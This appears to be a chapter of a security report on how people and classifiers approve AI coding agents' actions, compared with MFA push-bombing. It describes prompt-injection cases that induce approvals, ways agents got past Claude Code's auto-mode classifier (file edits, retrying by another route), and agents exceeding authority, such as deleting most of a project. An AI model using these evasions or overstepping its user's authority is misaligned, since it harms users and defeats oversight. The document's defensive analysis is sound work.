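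Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both therefore missed 110 commands, and adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

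People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who click through quickly may see more prompts, which could explain part of the fall even if nobody's attention declined.

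The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. A developer with a live customer database might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hiding the study's purpose was necessary because people who expect a dangerous prompt will look for one.

More importantly, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic had found few false alarms in a separate test, but that test used its own employees' work. It also published the experiment to justify a new default in its own product, and it compared the classifier with the existing prompt, which could be improved. These limits make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate for any particular group of users, but they are unlikely to reverse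 a result of 800 to 6.

### What users do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high rate isn't proof of carelessness. But users so seldom have a reason to say no that they can easily stop reading the prompts.

Many users have also set up standing approvals, which let an agent act without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run this way. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The second kind of rule allows nearly as much as the first, because an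 agent that can run any Python program can write one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

Sixty-two per cent of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that always-allow choices reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. A user who clicks "don't ask again" is thinking of the command in front of her, but the rule also covers later commands that planted text may have influenced.

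Code review offers evidence of fatigue outside experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Better agents could explain some of the rise in approval, but it tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

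Some of these habits lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. People are more likely to report damage than uneventful use, so these counts show how damage happens but don't measure how often it does.

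### Confidence and attention

People believe they are more careful than these results suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

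The survey suggests that people check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. An attacker therefore has good reason to make a request look expected, like the email to the auditor in the invoice case.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a compromised agent when they are not prompted for a decision. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job candidates or answering email, with an agent that an attack had already compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

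Only 2.7 per cent of participants across the study could describe the attack. Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something. This rose to 20.0 per cent with a warning beside every reply, and to 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when output was suspicious. The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's method section gives three groups of about 100 people, while its results give groups of 183, 60 and 60.

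Technical professionals did no better than other users. In the group with only the disclaimer, 6.8 per cent of them noticed something, compared with 9.6 per cent of other users. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but don't question how the agent produced it. The finance clerk, for example, might check the auditor's totals carefully without asking why the assistant chose that attachment.

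### Rules that users write in advance

If people answer permission requests badly in the middle of a task, they might decide better beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

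One group approved or refused each action themselves. In another group, a language model let 8 harmless actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. The remaining participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Participants who wrote rules were the least protected, blocking about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who answered every request. This was because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up. When asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that answered every request and 46.1 per cent in the group with the model. Those approvals account for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran under user-written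 rules.

Nobody knows why the rule-writers were more willing to approve. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected, but participants in all three groups reported about the same sense of control. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules, but the result was similar without those participants.

Some of those approvals may also have been reasonable, since no attacker was involved and a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance she hadn't requested. But participants also approved actions similar to ones they had ruled out earlier that session, in sample questions they answered before the day began. Where they had said "never" but then set the rule to "ask", they approved 24 of 56 excessive actions.

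### What an approval is worth as evidence

The test for a supplier's note about consent also applies to the clerk's own yes. Its value as evidence that an action is safe is a ratio:

approval rate for safe requests ÷ approval rate for unsafe requests

A ratio of 1 means the approval provides no information, since the person would have said yes either way. A higher ratio means the approval gives the harness more information.

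| Setting | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage data and tester study | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 |
| Ledger study, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Yan, every action approved separately | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Ledger study, Cumulative Consent Ledger | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |

The rows come from different people, tasks and kinds of danger, so they can't be used to rank the four designs. The two ledger rows can be compared with each other, because Hossain and colleagues tested both interfaces on the same requests. Anthropic's row is the roughest, because its 97 per cent comes from ordinary users and covers all prompts, including any dangerous ones, while its 86.4 per cent comes from the paid testers. But even if people approved every safe request, its ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16.

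If one request in 100 is dangerous, the odds that a given request is safe are 99 to 1, and an approval multiplies those odds by the ratio. With Anthropic's figures, the odds become about 111 to 1, so 0.9 per cent of approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of all requests. With the ledger's ratio, about 0.3 per cent of approved requests are dangerous.

An attacker can lower the ratio further by making unsafe requests look like safe ones, which is how induced approvals work. If a request to send raw invoices looks exactly like a request to send totals, the clerk will approve both equally often however carefully she reads, so her approval is no evidence that a request is safe.

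A refusal is better evidence than an approval. By the same rough figures, people refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests and 3 per cent of all requests, a ratio of about 4.5. A harness should therefore take a refusal seriously, even from a user who approves almost everything. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one developer who had refused several requests. The agent then carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the clicks may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

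### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes attention as a finite pool, so every routine question leaves less for a dangerous one. On this view, referring more actions to the user can make a guard less safe.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated approval fatigue with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes after each prompt. The best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't establish how many prompts an agent should use. They conclude that asking less often helps only if the prompts that remain are the important ones.

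Yan's experiment suggests that even this may not be enough. The model referred every excessive action to the participants and filtered out most of the harmless ones, so they should have refused 7 of the 10 requests they saw. They still approved 46.1 per cent of those 7, no better than people who had to answer all 18. The day was too short to rule out a benefit over longer sessions, since the steep drop in Anthropic's study came after 50 prompts. But people evidently approve some bad requests for reasons other than fatigue, and showing them fewer prompts doesn't make each prompt more informative.

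### Reviewing plans

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They engage more with a plan, which describes the work in terms they understand and comes before they are busy with something else.

People who reject some plans may still miss an attack. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Approval can also come before there is an attack to notice. In the invoice attack, the clerk would approve the plan before the assistant read the planted note, and emailing report.csv to the auditor would still match the plan's wording.

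Plan review therefore helps settle what the user wants. It protects her from planted text only if the harness then makes the agent follow the plan and checks the data each step sends, as CaMeL does with its data policies.

### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the user's answer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

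According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. This keeps instructions planted in tool results from reaching the classifier directly, and keeps a misled agent's justifications from influencing it. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns the agent about suspected injections. File edits inside the project skip the classifier, because version control makes them easy to review.

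In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a real remark by the user as approval for an action it didn't cover. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence". For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. An assistant that takes "good, thanks" as permission to send a workbook makes the same mistake. Moving the decision to another model doesn't solve this problem, because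 that model can misread the user's remarks too.

The classifier improved before it became the default. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with artificial cases and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. Its miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks Apollo had not shared, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7 per cent figure applies to these deliberately hostile cases, not to ordinary use.

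Data from real sessions are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions, and people may choose auto mode for different work, so the gap could have other causes.

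Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded even without permission checks. The attacks were also fixed in advance and tuned on an older model. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher who built new attacks got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs for each version, which is a small sample.

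The strongest evidence against the classifier comes from an independent stress test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The test used 128 requests for server administration work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of those that went beyond the user's authority.

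More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined, letting through 70.3 per cent of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the authorized ones.

The classifier's performance depends heavily on the task, as measured by the ratio used above for people. Anthropic's figures of 0.4 per cent false alarms and 11 per cent missed give the classifier a ratio of about 9, far better than any of the human ratios. On the ambiguous tasks, the ratio is 68.1 ÷ 70.3, or slightly below 1, so a pass from the classifier was no evidence that the user had authorized the action. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload, and their test came before the August improvements. Still,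 vague requests are common, such as a clerk telling her assistant to finish setting up the auditor's access.

A classifier that reads only the command can miss harm in a script that the command runs, just as a developer can approve a commit without knowing what its hook will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tasks with this kind of hidden harm. With no approval step, 71.6 per cent of the tasks ended in damage, compared with 62.7 per cent with auto mode. They used an agent and a classifier from companies other than Anthropic, so the study tests auto mode's design, not Anthropic's models.

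Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a judging model, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When it replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, damage fell to 6.9 per cent. It blocked only 2.0 per cent of matching tasks in which the script was harmless.

A trial run works for files because software can restore them. A sent email can't be recalled, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run and reports attempted connections. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, for example by writing a script that does nothing harmful until it runs outside the trial environment.

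In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then gets these questions when something has probably gone wrong, and after a long stretch without practice in answering them. The classifier also gives great weight to what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's input. A user who pastes in a misled agent's advice could therefore authorize an action that the classifier would otherwise have blocked.

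### Forbidding some actions outright

The harness can refuse a few actions without asking anyone. Auto mode has a category called hard denies, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve these, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself to go ahead.

That is better than showing her a prompt she would probably accept, but the classifier still has to recognize the action as a leak. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the text of a command and not its effect. For example, an agent barred from using the usual delete command can delete the same file through another program. The researchers recommend placing the rule on the file itself, so that it applies whichever program tries to open or change it.

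Bans also block some legitimate work. In Yan's experiment, the 16 "never" rules stopped 31 excessive actions and 11 that the user's task required. How much legitimate work a ban blocks depends on how closely the banned category matches the excessive actions. Every action that read private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

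A company is better placed than its clerk to make such a choice, because it can consider the whole category once, without a deadline. A label that keeps raw invoices inside the company is one such ban. If a tax inspector asked for the originals, an employee would have to send them manually.

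## Push-bombing: asking until someone says yes

A person who refuses a dangerous request may approve it if asked again. Attackers have long exploited this in multi-factor login, where they use a stolen password to send approval requests to the account owner's phone until she accepts one. This technique, called push-bombing or MFA fatigue, resembles an attack on an agent's confirmation requests, but people seem to approve far fewer of these login prompts than of an agent's requests.

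### A login approved with one tap

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the login in three steps. The user enters her username and password. The identity platform, which checks them, sends a notification to an app on her phone. She opens the notification and approves the login, and the platform lets her in. A thief who has only the password can trigger the notification but can't approve it.

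A thief who has the password can trigger a new login notification on the owner's phone each time he enters it. CISA describes attackers who send hundreds in a short time. The owner may accept one by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because she assumes it belongs to a login of her own. The attack needs no flaw in the phone or the platform, because the thief enters the correct password and the owner herself approves the login.

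### Uber and Cisco in 2022

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, which sent the contractor an approval request each time, and got in when the contractor accepted one. The attacker used that account to reach several others, which gave access to tools such as Slack and G-Suite. The attacker downloaded internal messages, as well as data from a tool that Uber's finance team used to manage invoices. At the time of the update, Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its public apps.

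Cisco discovered a similar intrusion in May 2022. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, traced it to an employee's personal Google account, where the browser had saved the employee's Cisco password. Over several days, the attacker combined repeated prompts with phone calls from callers posing as support organizations the employee trusted. After the employee accepted a prompt, the attacker enrolled new devices for multi-factor login and could then approve logins without the employee. Cisco removed the attacker, who tried for weeks to get back in but failed.

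Neither company published the number of prompts, so these cases show what one acceptance can cost but not how much persistence it takes.

### How often people accept

The best-known figure comes from *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) by Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, who wrote that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A request is simple if the user can approve it without copying anything from the login screen. The figure covers phone calls and text messages as well as push notifications, and Weinert doesn't describe the studies behind it.

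Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports on 15,000 push attacks recorded by Duo, Cisco's login product, between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5 per cent of them. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

These failures are few compared with the attacks that multi-factor login stops. Meyer and Burt (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity and found that more than 99.99 per cent of those with multi-factor login stayed secure during the study. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that multi-factor login can block over 99 per cent of identity-based attacks. But attackers try many accounts. Petri, writing for the security company Semperis, cites a Microsoft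 count of almost 6,000 push-bombing attempts a day by mid-2023.

Attackers were still using the technique in 2025 and 2026. DomainTools cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, which found prompt bombing in 14 per cent of social engineering incidents. Al Bawaba's *Cisco Talos Report* says that attackers bypassed or abused multi-factor login in nearly a third of the incidents Talos handled in one quarter of 2025. Cisco Talos (2026) found abuse of authentication in 65 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35 per cent in the first.

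The 65 per cent figure counts push-bombing together with stolen session tokens, devices that attackers enrolled, and fake login pages that relay everything the victim enters to the real site, so it doesn't show that push-bombing itself has grown. Because Talos sees only organizations that called for help, its percentages don't measure the chance that a given prompt will succeed.

### What 69 prompts would achieve

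Suppose each prompt has the same chance *p* of approval and no prompt affects another. The chance that the user accepts at least one of *n* prompts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent, an attacker needs 69 prompts for an even chance of getting at least one yes. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 100 prompts and 95 per cent with 300.

Weinert's figure supports the 1 per cent chance for the first prompt only. The Duo data are roughly compatible with a 1 per cent chance for every prompt, since an attack of five prompts would then succeed 4.9 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent Talos reports. But Talos doesn't give the average number of prompts per attack. If attackers typically sent two, the chance per prompt would be about 2.5 per cent.

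Neither source supports the assumption of independence. If one user in a hundred approved every prompt and the other 99 never approved any, Weinert's figure would still be 1 per cent, but sending 69 prompts to a single user would succeed only 1 per cent of the time. An attacker with 69 stolen passwords would do much better to send one prompt to each owner, which would still give an even chance of getting an approval. Attackers seem to have noticed something like this, since in the Duo data they usually sent a few prompts and then moved on to the next person.

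Repeated prompts can also annoy the recipient, which makes her more likely to accept, or make her suspicious, which makes her less likely to. A convincing phone call can matter more than another ten prompts. Acceptances are concentrated in the first few requests, which may mean that the odds fall with each prompt or just that few attackers continued to twenty.

### Why agent requests pass the first time

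An attacker who can shape an agent's request seldom needs to repeat it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands at the first attempt. If each login prompt had a 1 per cent chance of being approved, an attacker would have to send 199 of them to have the same chance of getting at least one approval.

A second attempt would raise the success rate to 98 per cent if agent requests were independent, but they probably aren't. A tester who refused a command because she understood it would probably refuse it again, so an exact repeat should add less than the formula predicts. A reworded request might add more, particularly late in a session, since testers refused less often as they answered more prompts. Mistakes can also be correlated across users, because the same planted text can mislead everyone whose agent reads it.

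The two figures come from different people facing different dangers, so the gap between 1 and 86 per cent is not a precise measurement, but a large gap makes sense. A login prompt that arrives while the clerk is eating dinner is itself a warning, because she knows she isn't logging in. She can follow the simple rule of refusing any prompt she didn't cause, without reading the details. Her assistant's requests come during a task she started, among many legitimate ones, so no rule that simple separates the bad request from the rest.

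An experiment shows that people do badly when a login prompt loses this advantage. In *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) had 20 people log in 32 times each. In half of the sessions, a simulated attacker logged in just after the participant, so the attacker's prompts appeared above the participant's.

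Participants approved 98.4 per cent of the genuine logins. They also approved an attacker's prompt in 68.2 per cent of sessions where it showed the wrong location and network address, and in 98.7 per cent where those details matched their own. The ratio used earlier for agent confirmations is therefore 1.4 in the first case and about 1 in the second, where an approval was no evidence that the login was genuine. Nineteen of the 20 had noticed several notifications for one login, but only four of them blamed an attacker. Most of the others had no explanation or assumed the system had sent duplicates.

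Twenty participants are too few for a precise rate. They were mostly young graduates, and they were playing a role on a borrowed phone with no account of their own at risk. The researchers had also told them to check the login details.

This study also shows the problem with assuming that attempts are independent. Jubur and colleagues calculate that two or three attempts at the attack with the wrong location would raise its success rate from 68 to 90 or 97 per cent, if every attempt were equally likely to work. But over eight sessions each, nine of the 20 participants approved the attacker's prompt every time and four never did. Because those four were apparently immune, the success rate would probably have levelled off near 80 per cent.

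Real attackers exploit timing too. In the Duo data for the United States, fraudulent prompts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day.

### Number matching

Number matching prevents a user from approving a login with an absent-minded tap. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the app on her phone. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type, even if she wants to approve the login to stop the prompts. In Microsoft's version the number has two digits, so a random guess would be right about once in a hundred tries. Each prompt has a new number, so sending more prompts gains the attacker little.

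Weinert reports that number matching and a display of the login's location and application "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" when Microsoft tested them together in live customer environments. This is the strongest measured effect available, but Microsoft sells the product, and the report doesn't give the number of customers or the length of the test. The test also doesn't show how much each measure contributed. The 2021 experiment suggests that number matching accounted for most of the effect, since people often approved logins from the wrong location.

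It matters that the user has to type the number. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) tested a weaker design in which both screens show a code and the user only has to compare them before tapping. The 65 participants approved more than 95 per cent of genuine logins, but also about half of the fraudulent ones, where the codes differed. Results were similar for four- and six-character codes. A design that lets users skip the comparison evidently depends on their attention, whereas typing the number requires them to find it first.

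An attacker can still get around number matching by giving the victim the number, for example in a phone call from a fake support desk. A fake login page can also show the victim the number, by passing the victim's password to the real site and displaying the number it returns. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* therefore classes number matching as resistant to push-bombing but vulnerable to phishing.

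Passkeys and hardware security keys address both problems, because a fake page can't use their responses and the attacker has no approval prompt to send to a phone. CISA describes these methods, known as FIDO or WebAuthn, as the only widely available phishing-resistant login. Its alert (CISA, 2022) recommends adopting them, and using number matching until that is done. Talos gave much the same advice in 2026.

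### Limits on prompts and what a refusal reveals

A platform can also limit the number of prompts. CybersecTools' *What is MFA Fatigue Attack?* describes products that lock or flag an account after too many denied or unanswered requests. If each prompt has a 1 per cent chance of being accepted, a limit of ten would hold the attacker's chance of success to 9.6 per cent, and a limit of five to 4.9 per cent. In the Duo data, most acceptances came within the first five requests, so a limit of ten would probably have prevented few of them. Locking the account could also let anyone with the password keep the owner out.

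It is better to act on the first denial. The platform sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password, so a prompt the owner didn't cause probably means a stranger has the password. CISA recommends investigating every denied prompt. Weinert recommends that the system require a new password when a risky login fails at the approval step, because that stops the prompts. AttackCost's *MFA fatigue* suggests an alert for bursts of denials, which would catch the attack later than a response to the first one.

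Agents need a similar response because they also retry after a rejection, as many did with Hossen's gate. If the clerk refuses to send a workbook to an unknown address, the harness could block that address for the rest of the task so a reworded request doesn't reach her. But the planted text stays in the context window and can influence the next step. The nearest equivalent to changing the password is restarting the session without the document that caused the request, if someone can find it.

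### What a matched number would prove about an agent's request

Suppose the clerk's company added number matching to her assistant. The assistant's window would show a number, and she would have to type it into her phone before the assistant could send anything outside the company. This would stop a thief who had started a session elsewhere with her password, because the number would be on the thief's screen. It would also prevent her from approving a request with a stray tap.

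Number matching would not protect against the supplier's planted note. The clerk can see the number in her own session, so she types it correctly and the raw invoices go to the auditor. A matched number shows that the person who answered could see the session, but it gives no information about what the request does.

The company could calculate the number from the recipient and the attachment, much as European banks do with payment details. Changing either one later would invalidate her approval, but she could still copy the number without reading what it stood for. Asking her to type part of the action itself, such as the recipient's address, would make her look at something that matters. None of these login studies tested this approach, and it would help only if she typed the address from memory or her own records, not from the request.

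The four attacks differ in what the attacker falsifies, and so in what a defence has to check:

| | Forged approval | Induced approval | Consent phishing | Push-bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is false | The answer, because the user gave none | The impression the request gives of the action | The application's identity or purpose | The suggestion that the account's owner is logging in |
| Who is deceived | The model or the harness | The user | The account holder | The account holder, unless she accepts only to stop the prompts |
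| How many attempts it needs | Often one | Often one | One approval, though attackers may email many people | 69 for an even chance at an independent 1% each, but most recorded acceptances came within five |
| What the yes releases | The pending action, or lasting access if the action grants it | The pending action, including any part the user didn't notice | A token for mail, files or other data, often for months | A signed-in session with the account's permissions |
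| Which defence works | An answer channel that the agent can't operate, or a check against the authority envelope | A description built from the real action and its data sources, with firm limits on what the user can approve | Limits on user consent, and review by an administrator | Phishing-resistant login, or number matching until that is in place |
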